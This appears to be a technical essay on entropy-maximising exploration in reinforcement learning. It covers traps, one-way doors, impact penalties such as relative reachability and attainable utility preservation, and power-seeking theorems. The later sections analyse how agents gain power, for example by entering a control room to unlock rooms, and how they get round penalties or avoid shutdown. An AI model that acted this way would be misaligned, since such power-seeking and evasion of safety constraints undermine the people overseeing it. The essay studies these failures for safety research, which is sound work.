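Without discounting, the incentive to delay entering a trap has no upper limit. *Entropy Maximization for Markov Decision Processes Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2018) shows that the maximum path entropy is finite only if the agent's moves eventually become completely predictable, as they do in a trap. In one of its examples, the agent can stay in a state for 1/δ steps on average before leaving. Path entropy grows without bound as δ shrinks, so no memoryless policy is optimal.

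### What the agents did

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested the principle in a grid of four rooms with 104 locations and a food source in one corner of each room. The path-entropy agent stored up to 100 units of energy, used one per step, and died when it ran out. They compared it with an agent rewarded for staying alive and one that moved at random. The reward-seeking agent picked a random action 45% of the time, a rate they chose so that it survived as long as the path-entropy agent.

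In runs of up to 50,000 steps, the path-entropy agent entered all four rooms and visited every location, except when the food gave little energy. The reward-seeking agent spent most of its time near one food source, and the random agent died before it had explored much. When the path-entropy agent's energy was low, it headed straight for food with almost no randomness.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues found similar behaviour in other simulations. A mouse learned to lure a cat around an obstacle and then reach the food the cat had been blocking, and it risked getting caught only when it was close to starving. In a cart-and-pole task, the entropy-maximising agent swung the pole widely without letting it pass 36 degrees, the angle at which the run failed. An agent rewarded only for survival kept the pole nearly upright, which left a larger margin. The researchers describe the entropy-maximising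 agent's behaviour as somewhat risky.

*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) also measured state coverage, comparing a path-entropy agent with one based on active inference, a framework in which agents seek preferred observations and avoid uncertain ones. As the active-inference agent's precision setting rose from 0.5 to 10, it survived longer, but its state entropy fell from 2.7 to 0.7 nats because it settled beside one food source. At the setting where the two agents survived about equally long, the path-entropy agent travelled between the two food sources 13.3 times per thousand steps, compared with 3.8 for the active-inference agent, and spread its time more evenly over the grid.

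These results are good evidence that maximising path entropy can produce both survival and wide coverage. But in the grid worlds and the cart-pole, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues calculated the policy from the true transition probabilities, so the agent knew from the start what would happen if its energy ran out. If an agent without that knowledge faced two identical doors, one of which led to a trap, the principle would not help it choose between them.

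### The avoidance depends on how the designer models the trap

Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, argues that the goal-directed behaviour of such agents depends on a survival instinct implicit in how the designer divides the world into actions and states. The ten-state environment illustrates this if the trap is a locked room with a control panel whose ten buttons can be pressed but have no effect. The agent can then get ln 10 nats per step by pressing buttons at random, as much as it gets outside. It has no reason to stay out, so it chooses all ten moves equally often and has a 10% chance of entering the trap at every step, whatever the discount factor.

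In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) found that an entropy-maximising agent can head for states it can't leave. They used a grid world with a cliff, where the right-hand column consists of target states that the agent can't leave but where all four actions remain available. When they trained the agent on action entropy alone and started it on the right, it headed for those states. Fewer actions were safe in the cells beside the cliff.

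With a small change to the formula, the agent also stops avoiding absorbing states. Many algorithms measure the entropy of the agent's actions relative to a default policy that picks every available action equally often. A state with one action then gets the same score as a state with nine, and Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues showed that the best policy is a random walk that ignores absorbing states.

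Raising β can also draw agents into unpredictable areas. When half of the cart's track was unpredictable, agents with a higher β spent more time in that half, which could shorten their lives considerably. In the four-room grid, a room where actions had random effects also attracted agents with a high β, but agents with a longer horizon spent less time in it because they couldn't reliably get food there.

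Path entropy also can't help when every option is a trap. Viteri and colleagues built a five-state example in which the agent makes one choice and then stays where it lands. One action reveals a fact about the environment, and the other leads at random to one of two uninformative states. With β = 1, the best policy takes the random action two-thirds of the time, because that action adds ln 2 nats of transition entropy at the only step where entropy is possible.

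### Why state entropy counts a trap as one more state

Akshay, Goyal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Entropy Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* that path entropy is a sum over steps, with each term depending only on the current state. It therefore works like an ordinary reward, and a step in a one-action trap always earns zero. State entropy depends on all the visits together. A step in the trap earns −ln d(trap), where d(trap) is the trap's share of visits, so the reward is high as long as the agent has spent little time there.

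In the ten-state environment, a coverage-seeking agent maximises entropy by spending a tenth of its time in each state, including the trap. It can't leave the trap, so it has to visit it last. The next table gives the best policy under each way of averaging over time, derived from the definitions.

| How time counts | Best policy | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| A run of 100 steps | Visit each ordinary state 10 times, then enter the trap with 10 steps left | ln 10 = 2.303 |
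| Discounted, γ = 0.99 | Cover the ordinary states evenly, then enter after about 229 steps | 2.303 |
| One endless run | Never enter | ln 9 = 2.197 |
| Endless runs, averaged | Go straight into the trap in one run out of ten, and never in the others | 2.303 |

In the discounted case, an agent that enters the trap after t steps spends the remaining share γ^t of its discounted time there, which is about 0.1 for γ = 0.99 and t = 229. The first two policies do the same thing in every run, so they are also optimal under the single-run objective.

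An entropy-maximising agent stays out of the trap only in a single run that never ends. If it enters the trap in such a run, the time it spends there eventually outweighs all the time before, so in the long run it spends 100% of its time in the trap and its state entropy is zero. The argument that an explorer avoids traps because they end exploration is therefore correct for state entropy in this case, but it fails if the designer adds a deadline, a discount factor or an average over runs.

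The last row requires the agent to make one random decision at the start and remember it. A memoryless policy that keeps visiting all nine ordinary states and has any chance of entering the trap will eventually enter it in every run. With a discount, however, a memoryless policy reaches the maximum by entering the trap with a small probability at each step. This probability is (1−γ)/(9γ) if the agent starts in a random ordinary state. The next table compares it with the path-entropy agent's probability when the trap has a single action.

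| Discount factor | Chance per step, state entropy | Chance per step, path entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 9 | 1 in 83 |
| 0.9 | 1 in 81 | 1 in 3.5 billion |
| 0.99 | 1 in 891 | about 1 in 10^95 |

A higher discount factor makes both agents more careful, but by very different amounts. At 0.99, the coverage-seeking agent still always enters the trap eventually, after 891 steps on average.

Some methods spread visits over state-action pairs instead of states, which reduces the time spent in a one-action trap but doesn't eliminate it. If the ordinary states have 81 moves among themselves and the trap has one, the entropy-maximising policy for a long run of fixed length spends about 1/82 of its time in the trap, or about the last 120 steps out of 10,000.

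A limit on time in the trap only postpones entry. If the agent may spend at most 5% of its time there, it enters with 5 steps left instead of 10, or after about 298 steps instead of 229 with the discount. If the limit instead allows an average of 0.05 entries per run, the agent enters at the first opportunity in one run out of twenty and spends the other 99 steps there, because this brings the trap's average share as close to a tenth as the limit allows. Only a limit of zero keeps the agent out, and to set it the designer must already know that the state is a trap.

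### Random entry into a state with no exit

Viteri and colleagues' three-state environment, in which the averaged objective favours the random action over the informative test, also traps the agent. Both actions take the agent from its starting state into one of two others, which it can never leave.

Under the random action, the starting state has a discounted share of 1−γ, and each absorbing state has γ/2. The entropy is therefore

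h(γ) + γ ln 2, where h(γ) = −γ ln γ − (1−γ) ln(1−γ).

No policy can do better. For γ = 0.99, the value is 0.74 nats, of which 0.69 come from uncertainty about where the agent will get stuck. The value approaches ln 2 as γ approaches 1.

Viteri and colleagues' agent has to enter a trap, so the example doesn't show what an entropy maximiser would do if it could stay free. With a third action that keeps it at the start, the agent can spend a third of its time in each state, for an entropy of ln 3 = 1.10 nats. At γ = 0.99 it does so by waiting about 40 steps, just long enough to equalise the shares, and then entering one of the two traps at random.

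### A one-way door

An irreversible step needn't lead to a dead end. Suppose an agent starts in a room of 10 states with a one-way door to a room of 30. The agent can move freely within each room and can reach the door in one step from any state in the first room.

In a run of 200 steps, the best policy spends 50 steps in the first room and then goes through the door for the remaining 150. It visits each of the 40 states five times, for an entropy of ln 40 = 3.69 nats, compared with ln 10 = 2.30 nats if it stays in the first room. The maximum would be the same if the door opened both ways. Losing access to the first room doesn't lower the agent's entropy, because by then it has finished its visits there.

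In a single infinite run, irreversibility does lower the entropy the agent can reach, because once it crosses, the share of time it spent in the first room tends to zero. The agent gets ln 30 = 3.40 nats if it crosses, 0.29 less than with a two-way door but 1.10 more than if it stays. It crosses whenever the room beyond the door is larger than the one it leaves. If the rooms were swapped, it would stay in the larger one, whereas an agent with 200 steps would still cross with 50 steps left.

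Maximising path entropy doesn't keep the agent in the first room either, because it discourages only steps that reduce later choice, and going through the door increases it. If the agent can move to any state in its current room in one step, it has 30 moves to choose from beyond the door and about 10 before it. With γ = 0.99, the policy that maximises path entropy goes through the door with a probability of about 66% at every step, so it usually leaves within two steps. A state-entropy maximiser with the same discount can stay for about 29 steps.

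Whether the crossing matters depends on what the first room contains. The entropy objective weights states in both rooms equally, so if the first room has the charging station or the only exit from the building, the designer has to account for that separately, with a cost or a requirement that the agent be able to return.

### Keeping away from the edge

Action entropy has a more useful effect near dangers that the designer has already marked. Massiani and colleagues note that an agent that takes only safe actions can have an action entropy of at most ln n in a state with n safe actions. In their cliff world, a cell beside the cliff has three safe actions and an open cell has four, so the maximum is 1.10 nats instead of 1.39. A controller that maximises future action entropy therefore loses a little near the edge and in the cells that lead there, so it tends to keep its distance, although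 the reward has no term for distance.

The temperature parameter sets how much action entropy counts compared with reward. When Massiani and colleagues raised it, the agent's most likely path moved further from the cliff and took longer to reach the target. With action entropy as the only objective, an agent that started on the left headed for the top left corner instead of the target.

They obtained this result by removing the unsafe actions, which requires knowing which actions are unsafe. They then proved that penalising failure can work instead. For any tolerance, a large enough penalty keeps the probability of unsafe actions within it and makes the agent behave almost as if those actions had been removed. No finite penalty matches removal exactly, because a policy that maximises action entropy gives every action some chance. But once the penalty passes a finite threshold, the most likely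 action in each state is safe.

The penalty has to rise with the temperature to keep deterring the agent. Suppose an agent has four actions, one of which incurs a penalty of 5 but has no effect on its future. At a temperature of 1, the best policy takes that action 0.2% of the time. At a temperature of 5, it takes it 11% of the time, and at very high temperatures almost a quarter of the time. Massiani and colleagues found in the cliff world that a high enough temperature overcomes any fixed penalty. The entropy term can therefore make the agent go over the edge, even though it can also keep the agent away from it.

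In the experiments with simulated machines, the controllers trained without noise and were then tested under disturbances, always taking the most likely action in each state. One machine was a pendulum rewarded for leaning at 40 degrees, an angle it couldn't hold without eventually falling past the limit of 90. Controllers trained at higher temperatures leaned less and withstood stronger disturbances. A one-legged hopping robot also became more robust, but it hopped more slowly, and in some training runs it learned to stand still.

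None of this applies to state entropy. A cell beside the cliff counts as much as any other, so an agent maximising state entropy spends as much time there as in a cell in the middle of the floor. If 3 of 20 safe cells border the cliff, and an unforeseen gust pushes the agent over on 1% of the steps it spends in them, the agent falls about once every 670 steps. Adding action entropy to the objective would reduce its time at the edge but make its coverage less even.

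### Resets and the assumption that nothing is final

Much of the theory excludes traps by assuming ergodicity, as Adamczyk and colleagues do. *Entropy Rate Maximization of Markov Decision Processes under Linear Temporal Logic Tasks* (2022) first solves the case in which all states can reach each other, and proves that any memoryless policy that maximises path entropy per step then keeps returning to every state. Santos and colleagues distinguish unichain environments, in which each deterministic policy has only one set of states where the agent can end up, from multichain ones, in which some policies have several. The ten-state environment and the two rooms are both multichain.

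These assumptions simplify the mathematics and are reasonable for a robot that can always drive back. But if every state stays reachable, no step is irreversible, so a proof that relies on these assumptions doesn't show what the agent would do when a step can't be undone.

Resets often make the assumption true in experiments. Adamczyk and colleagues tested their method in a grid world with a cliff, where stepping over the edge returned the agent to its starting position. The resulting policy steered away from the cliff because the start already got plenty of visits, and each return interrupted the agent's trip to less-visited states. This avoidance is not evidence of caution, since falling could be a useful shortcut if the far side of the grid were easier to reach from the start than from the cliff's edge.

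Resets also hide what a policy does without them. Suppose an agent trains in the ten-state environment in runs of 100 steps, with a reset after each. It enters the trap with ten steps left, the reset frees it, and the training records show perfectly even coverage. If the agent then runs for 10,000 steps without a reset, it still enters the trap after 90. It spends 99.1% of the run there, and its state entropy is 0.07 nats instead of 2.30. Viteri and colleagues likewise distinguish an algorithm's repeated resets in training from the single run in their example.

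## Do exploration bonuses conflict with penalties for irreversible change?

They often don't conflict, because an agent that maximises state entropy already has a reason to put off entering a trap, and a penalty for irreversible change gives it another. They conflict when an irreversible step leads to states the agent hasn't visited. The bonus rewards reaching the new states, while the penalty discourages losing access to the old ones. The outcome depends on how many new states the step makes reachable, which the agent usually doesn't know beforehand.

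### Two ways to measure impact

An impact penalty reduces an agent's reward when its actions change what it can reach or achieve, compared with a baseline such as doing nothing. Unlike a cost function, it doesn't require the designer to mark harmful states in advance.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure impact by the states that the agent could reach from the baseline and no longer can:

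d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0), summed over all states x.

Here s is the current state, s′ is the baseline state, and R(s; x) is the highest probability, under any policy, of ever reaching x from s. A discounted version of R also decreases as the time needed to reach x increases. At each step, the agent loses β × d from its reward, where β is the weight on the penalty d. It gains nothing for making new states reachable.

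Attainable utility preservation, by Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaces states with a list of auxiliary goals:

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ Q_i(s, ∅), summed over the auxiliary goals i.

Q_i(s, a) is the most reward the agent could still collect for goal i after taking action a, and ∅ means doing nothing. Because of the absolute value, the penalty applies when the agent becomes more able as well as when it becomes less able. Turner and colleagues wanted to penalize an agent that avoids shutdown for the abilities it keeps by doing so. Krakovna and colleagues warn that penalizing increases can also interfere with changes people want.

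The auxiliary goals don't need to resemble the real one. In Turner and colleagues' grid worlds, the agent avoided side effects with as few as five randomly generated auxiliary reward functions.

### Compared with what?

The obvious baseline, the agent's starting state, can make the agent interfere with what people do. In a grid world from Krakovna and colleagues, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent with this baseline and either of the two penalties takes the dish off the belt.

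Another option is to measure change against the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. The agent is then no longer penalized for what other people do, but it has a reason to undo its own good results. In a second grid world, it earns a reward for saving a vase from falling off the belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so every later step with an intact vase counts as a deviation. The agent therefore collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt.

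Krakovna et al. and Turner et al. both favour comparing each action with doing nothing for that one step, so that the agent is penalised only once for each change. Because some effects take time, the comparison also has to simulate what would happen if the agent stayed idle afterwards. This baseline can still miss harmful actions. If an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing would crash the car and spill any coffee in it, so the agent isn't penalised for spilling the coffee.

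### What it takes to stop the agent at a one-way door

The one-way door from the earlier example has 10 states on the near side and 30 beyond it. Before crossing, the agent can reach all 40 states, and afterwards only 30. With undiscounted reachability and the one-step baseline, it is penalized once, for losing 10/40 = 0.25 of the states. Crossing raises the entropy of its run from ln 10 to ln 40, a gain of 1.386 nats. The agent therefore crosses unless the penalty weight β exceeds 1.386/0.25, or about 5.5.

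If crossing makes a fraction f of all states unreachable, the threshold is ln(1/f)/f. The table, calculated from the definitions, shows how much the threshold changes when the same 40 states are split differently.

| States before the door | States beyond it | Share lost | Entropy gained (nats) | Weight that stops the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 4 | 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 1.39 |
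| 10 | 30 | 0.25 | 1.386 | 5.55 |
| 4 | 36 | 0.10 | 2.303 | 23.0 |
| 1 | 39 | 0.025 | 3.689 | 148 |

The top row has the same proportions as the environment with nine ordinary states and one trap. A coverage-seeking agent there enters the trap near the end of its run, gaining 0.105 nats, and a penalty weight of 0.12 is enough to keep it out. With a weight of 1, the agent avoids the trap but still goes through the door to the 30 states, which is roughly what a designer would want.

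The bottom rows are more worrying, because a designer who picks a weight of 10 based on the third row will find that the agent leaves for good when only four states lie on the near side. If one of those four is the charging station, losing it counts no more than losing any other state. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states people care about, but then someone has to know which states those are, as they would when writing a cost function.

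These numbers depend heavily on the baseline. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent incurs a penalty of 0.25β at every step after crossing, so in a 200-step run a weight of 0.08 is enough to keep it on the near side.

The thresholds assume that the designer computes entropy separately for each run. If the designer instead computes it from visits averaged over many runs, no finite weight stops the crossings entirely, for the same reason that no finite penalty kept the agent out of a hazard. At a weight of 6, the agent goes straight through the door in 40% of runs and straight into the trap in about one run in 2,000.

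Attainable utility preservation can be far weaker here. Suppose each auxiliary goal assigns every state a random reward between 0 and 1. A very patient agent cares only about the best state it can reach and stay in. Crossing reduces the states it can reach from 40 to 30, which lowers the average best reward from 0.976 to 0.968, a loss of less than 1%. Preventing the crossing then takes a penalty weight of about 172. If each auxiliary goal instead rewards a single state, the loss is again about 25%, and the required weight returns to about 5.5.

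### Paying an agent to break vases

Irreversible change can create new states as well as lead to existing ones. Suppose a room has ten positions and a vase, and the state includes whether the vase is intact, which makes 20 states. A coverage-seeking agent that never touches the vase sees ten of them. One that breaks it halfway through the run sees all 20 and gains ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats of entropy, so the objective rewards breaking the vase even though nobody intended it to.

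A relative reachability penalty stops the agent from breaking a single vase at any weight above 1.39, because breaking it puts half the states out of reach. With more vases, breaking the first puts half of all states out of reach, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on, so the total loss never exceeds 1. But the entropy gain keeps growing, since an agent that breaks k vases one by one can reach ln(10(k+1)) nats in a long enough run. At a weight of 2, the best policy leaves the vases alone if there are six but breaks all of them if there are seven.

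Krakovna and colleagues designed relative reachability to be sensitive to the size of the damage, because a simpler measure gave the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. In this example, relative reachability gives a larger penalty for breaking a hundred vases, but it is less than twice the penalty for breaking one.

A penalty for each broken vase would work better. At 0.3 nats per vase, the agent would break two no matter how many there were, and above 0.69 nats it would break none.

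### Adding a learned measure to a bonus

In *Learning the Arrow of Time*, Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019) found a measure that roughly counts broken vases. They train a network to assign each state a number h(s) that rises as much as possible over time in runs with random actions, while a second term keeps the numbers from growing without bound. h stays flat while the agent walks around, because moves back and forth cancel out, but it jumps when a vase breaks, because a broken vase never becomes whole again.

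The rise in h is then the penalty:

new reward = r − β × max(h(s′) − h(s), 0) for a step from s to s′.

Rahaman and colleagues made an early proposal for combining exploration bonuses with irreversibility penalties by saying that the reward r may include an exploration bonus, but their test didn't include one. An agent earned reward for approaching a goal on a 7 × 7 grid where each cell held a vase with probability one half. With the penalty, it broke fewer vases but reached the goal less often. Some goals may have been impossible to reach without breaking a vase, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the agent was too cautious.

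The same paper proposes a curiosity reward equal to the decrease in h, which favours steps that random behaviour rarely takes. In a grid of drying tomato plants, this reward closely tracked how much moisture the agent restored. Such a bonus can't conflict with the penalty, because both oppose what tends to happen by itself. But it doesn't measure coverage, and it gives an agent little reason to go through a one-way door that random walkers tend to pass through.

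The measure has known weaknesses. When Rahaman and colleagues added a clock to the state, the network's output partly tracked the clock, so every step looked somewhat irreversible.

### A penalty or a ban

A designer can also leave the bonus alone and limit the share of states the agent may lose. If 10 states lie before the door and 30 beyond it, crossing loses 25% of all states, so a 20% limit stops the agent. With four states before the door and 36 beyond, crossing loses only 10%, so the agent may pass. A percentage limit also allows the agent to lose more states when more lie beyond the door, since the same 10 states are only 0.3% of the total if there are 3,000 beyond. Limiting the number of lost states instead, say to five, would stop the agent at the 10-state door however many states lay beyond it, whereas under a weighted penalty a large enough gain can outweigh any loss.

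The limit has to apply to the whole run. If 40 states stand in a row and the agent can only move forward, each step loses just 2.5% of them, but the agent ends up stuck in the last one. The limit also shouldn't be an average over runs, because an average loss of at most 5% allows the agent to go through the 10-and-30 door in one run out of five, and an entropy maximiser will do so.

Krakovna and colleagues object that a ban on irreversible actions is too rigid, because a robot that must never do anything irreversible can't make an omelette. *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Ferret, 2021) compares a ban with a penalty in experiments, using the method from *There Is No Turning Back* (2021). A network receives two events from a run in shuffled order and predicts which came first. If its confidence is high, the step from one to the other counts as irreversible. The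 agent then either receives a fixed penalty for such steps or has them filtered out and picks again until it finds a reversible action.

The filter worked best when the irreversible step led to nothing valuable. On a task where a cart balances a pole, even random actions kept the pole up for the full 50,000 steps when the filter had a suitable confidence threshold. Standard learning agents kept it up for fewer than 3,000.

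Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back. About half its levels require an irreversible push, so a filter that blocked every such push would make those levels unsolvable. An agent penalized for irreversible pushes got stuck less often than one without the penalty and still solved nearly all levels.

Neither test gave the agent a coverage bonus, but a trap resembles the falling pole, and the door to 30 new states resembles a Sokoban push, so I expect the same division of labour in agents that have one.

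### An explorer's own data can mislead the estimate

Most learned measures of reversibility are trained on the agent's own runs. Coverage-seeking agents avoid returning to states they have just visited, so they are unusually bad at producing the data these measures need.

*Learning to Undo* (Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal, 2025) estimates Φ(s, a), the probability that the agent returns to state s within K steps of taking action a, and subtracts λ(1 − Φ) from the agent's reward. Suppose K is 20 and a coverage-seeking agent tours 40 states in a fixed order. It returns to each state exactly 40 steps later, so Φ is zero for every action, even though the agent could have turned back at any time. If it instead picks each next state at random, it returns within 20 steps 40% of the time, so reversible moves are still penalized.

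Sorstkins and colleagues criticise the event-ordering method for depending on the agent's habits in this way, but their own estimate depends on them too. Rahaman and colleagues avoid the problem by collecting data with random actions, but they acknowledge that random actions may never reach the interesting parts of a large environment.

People can instead label which states are irreversible. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) uses the fact that once a run has entered an irreversible state, every later state in it is irreversible too, so identifying the first such state is enough to label the whole run. A supervisor could find that state by binary search, checking about ten states in a run of 1,000 steps. These labels don't depend on how often the agent tends to turn back.

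On a grid with a cliff, the method of Sorstkins and colleagues cut falls by over 99.8% and raised the average return by 55%. On a simulated taxi task, it cut illegal actions by at least 99.9%. However, the method includes a rollback that returns the agent to its previous state when an action turns out much worse than expected, and their ablations show that the rollback accounted for most of the improvement. Rollback is possible in a simulator, but outside one it isn't available for irreversible actions, where it is most needed.

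### Experiments that come close

No published experiment appears to combine a state-entropy objective with relative reachability or attainable utility preservation. *From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) comes closest. It uses a grid world with lava, which kills the agent, and ice, on which the agent slides unpredictably. Its bonuses include information gain, which rewards the agent for improving its predictions, and empowerment, which rewards it for being in states where its actions determine what happens next.

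Over 10,000 steps, the agent rewarded only for information gain discovered the most states but often died, because it kept trying to learn the unlearnable ice and slid into the lava. The agent rewarded only for empowerment stayed where it started and never died. An agent rewarded with the sum of the two bonuses explored most of the grid and made more discoveries per death. The benefit was smaller when the agent learned its own representation of the grid from images.

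Empowerment is a poor stand-in for an impact penalty. The version Mantiuk and colleagues tested depends only on what the agent's next action can bring about, so an agent can go through a one-way door without lowering its empowerment if its next action has as many possible outcomes on the other side. Krakovna and colleagues add that an agent could destroy one option and create another without changing its empowerment. Mantiuk and colleagues also tested −ln of a state's visit frequency, the same bonus as in state-entropy maximisation, but only by itself.

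A permanent choice can also be bad in a way that neither an exploration bonus nor a reachability penalty captures. Viteri and colleagues describe a machine with two modes, and the agent's choice between them at startup is final. One mode reveals whether an alarm will ever ring, then switches the display off. The other keeps showing random digits and colours and never reveals whether the alarm will ring. They proved that with a count-based bonus, over any horizon of 64 steps or more, every optimal policy chooses the random display. A reachability penalty would favour that mode too, because it leaves more outputs within reach.

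A better test of combining exploration bonuses with irreversibility penalties would compare two versions of the same environment, one where actions can be undone and one where they can't. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for agents that train without resets, could serve this purpose because it varies how reversible its tasks are.

### Does a strong penalty freeze the agent?

The usual objection to impact penalties is that an agent penalized for every change will do nothing. Turner and colleagues' results show how this happens. Reaching the goal ended the episode, and the agent could then achieve none of its auxiliary goals, so the penalty equalled its full weight. The reward for finishing was 1 minus that weight, so the agent never finished when the weight was above 1.

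They reply that a designer can start with a high penalty weight and lower it until the agent does something useful, so that early mistakes are harmless. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) reports that attainable utility preservation also reduced side effects without hurting task performance in more complex environments built on Conway's Game of Life. However, *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) lists the weight, the baseline and the measure of change as three choices that remain difficult in practice. Krakovna and colleagues chose their weight by trying eight values in each grid world and keeping the one that scored best on the designer's true preferences, but a designer who could compute that score would have little need for the penalty.

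Freezing is a minor problem for an explorer with a correct map. Undiscounted relative reachability does not penalize moves the agent can reverse, so at any penalty weight the agent fully covers the near side of the one-way door and avoids only crossing it.

A penalty for irreversible change can block safe exploration when the agent has to learn which states are reachable. Krakovna and colleagues' agents estimate reachability from experience and treat a state as unreachable until they have seen a path to it. Suppose a coverage-seeking agent uses this rule in the 40-state environment and considers one new state at a time. Once it knows ten states, stepping into an eleventh appears to cut it off from all ten, because it has never seen a way back. The penalty is the same as for the one-way door, but the entropy gain is only 0.095 nats. At the weight of 5.5 that would stop it at the door, the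 agent stops exploring after three states. To cover even the ten states on the near side, it needs a weight below 0.47, which is too low to stop it at the door.

Krakovna and colleagues' agents avoided this problem because they began by acting randomly and started afresh in each episode, so they learned by accident how to return to earlier states. Gradually lowering the penalty's weight helps an explorer less than it helps an agent with a task, because the first sign that the weight is too low may be an irreversible step.

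The alternative is to assume that an untested step is reversible until the agent fails to return. Sorstkins and colleagues tried setting the agent's attitude to risk through optimistic, neutral and pessimistic starting values for Φ. An optimistic agent doesn't freeze, but it takes every irreversible step once. If it is reset after each run, it can use what it learned in the next one. Without resets, it learns that a step is irreversible only when it can no longer go back.

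## Do cost constraints keep a coverage-seeking agent from gaining power?

The one-way door took states away from the agent, but other steps give it access to more. Suppose an agent moves around a building with ten ordinary rooms, two hazardous ones and a control room. It can step from any open room to any other, or stay where it is. Thirty more rooms are locked until the agent enters the control room, which opens them for the rest of the run. Entering the control room harms nothing, so the designer has given it no cost. A limit on time in the hazardous rooms doesn't stop a coverage-seeking agent from unlocking the extra rooms, and it makes unlocking them slightly more worthwhile.

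### Power as the average best outcome

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. To calculate the power of a state s, one draws many reward functions R at random, finds the best value the agent could get from s under each, and averages:

Power(s) = (1−γ)/γ × average over R of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the largest total discounted reward the agent could collect starting from s. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent does not control its current state. The factor in front keeps the result finite as the discount factor γ approaches 1.

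If each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, an agent that can go to any of n states and stay there expects a reward of n/(n+1) per step. The table gives the power of some situations in the building for γ = 0.99.

| Situation | Power |
|---|---|
| Agent switched off for good | 0.500 |
| Ordinary room, control room bricked up | 0.923 |
| Ordinary room, doors locked, control room accessible | 0.974 |
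| Any room, doors open | 0.977 |

By this measure, the agent has nearly all its power before it opens any doors, because it could open them with its next step. Bricking up the control room would reduce the agent's power far more than entering the room would increase it.

### A vote among reward functions

Turner and colleagues' theorem concerns what is optimal for "most" reward functions. To define "most", they group each reward function with all the functions made by shuffling its rewards among the states. Most reward functions favour one action over another if, in every such group, at least as many functions favour the first as favour the second.

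Suppose two actions lead to separate parts of the environment, and the options after the first include a copy, with relabelled states, of the options after the second. Turner and colleagues proved that the first action is then optimal for most reward functions, at any discount factor. If the agent can't come back after the second action, the first also leads to at least as much power for most reward functions. Few environments are symmetric enough for this result. A second theorem applies more widely, but only to agents that maximise long-run average reward. These agents tend to end up in the part of the environment that offers more possible long-run behaviours, and to avoid a shutdown state, which offers only one.

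In the building, an agent that maximises average reward goes to the room with the highest reward and stays there. That room is the control room or one of the thirty locked rooms in 31 of every 43 shuffles, so entering the control room is optimal in 72% of shuffles.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the argument to agents that aren't optimal. It covers any decision procedure with an adjustable parameter, such as a reward function. If each setting that leads to a smaller set of outcomes can be shuffled into n different settings that lead to a larger set, then at least n times as many settings lead to the larger set. In the paper's Pac-Man example, the player can die at once or survive to eat a cherry or an apple. Whenever death has the highest reward, swapping its reward with that of either fruit makes survival best, so survival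 is best under twice as many reward settings as death.

### Why state entropy needs its own argument

A majority vote over relabeled versions of the objective doesn't apply to state entropy. Entropy isn't a reward function over states, and shuffling the room labels leaves it unchanged, so there is only one version.

Turner and Tadepalli's theorem doesn't help either, because we can't apply it without already knowing what the procedure does. A procedure that ignores its parameter fails the theorem's condition if it always chooses the smaller set, and meets it trivially if it always chooses the larger one.

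The direct calculation gives a stronger result than the vote. Every extra state the agent can reach raises the maximum entropy, so an entropy maximiser enters the control room every time, while a reward maximiser with shuffled rewards enters it 72% of the time. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) shows that an agent with a randomly generated utility function, by contrast, isn't always more likely to choose the branch with the larger set of options.

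State-marginal matching, where a designer picks a target distribution over states, connects the two cases. If the target is one room chosen at random, there is a 72% chance that the agent has to enter the control room. This rises to 93% with two random rooms and 98% with three. Any target with more than twelve rooms requires entering the control room, so maximising entropy does too, since it amounts to a target of all 43.

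*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) argues that agents can seek power to keep their options open, as well as to get resources for some other goal. A coverage-seeking agent has a slightly different motive, because it gains from being in the rooms, and the ability to enter them has no value in itself. If the control room could only be used to switch off the security cameras, the agent would have no reason to switch them off.

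This depends on what the designer counts as a state. If the state also records whether the doors are open, the first twelve rooms count twice. There are then 55 states, and opening the doors is worth 1.52 nats instead of 1.28.

### What a limit on the hazards does

With no limit, the agent opens the doors and divides its time equally among 43 rooms, so it spends 31/43, or 72%, in the control room and the rooms it unlocks. If the designer bans the two hazards, this share rises to 31/41, or 76%. The table gives the highest entropy the agent can reach with and without opening the doors.

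| Limit on hazard time | Time in the control room and beyond | Entropy, doors open (nats) | Entropy, doors locked (nats) | Gain from opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.1% | 3.76 | 2.48 | 1.28 |
| 5% | 72.1% | 3.76 | 2.42 | 1.34 |
| 1% | 74.9% | 3.74 | 2.34 | 1.40 |
| 0 | 75.6% | 3.71 | 2.30 | 1.41 |

The gain grows as the limit tightens because the agent has fewer other places to go. Opening the doors also means the 5% limit no longer restricts the agent. Without the limit, an agent confined to the first twelve rooms would spend 17% of its time in the hazards, but an agent with 43 rooms to visit would spend only 4.7% there.

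### A cost on the control room

Suppose the designer realises that the control room matters, gives it the same cost of 1 per step as the hazards, and limits the agent's combined time in all three places to 5%. The agent spends 1.7% of its time in each, opens the doors as before and loses 0.003 nats of entropy.

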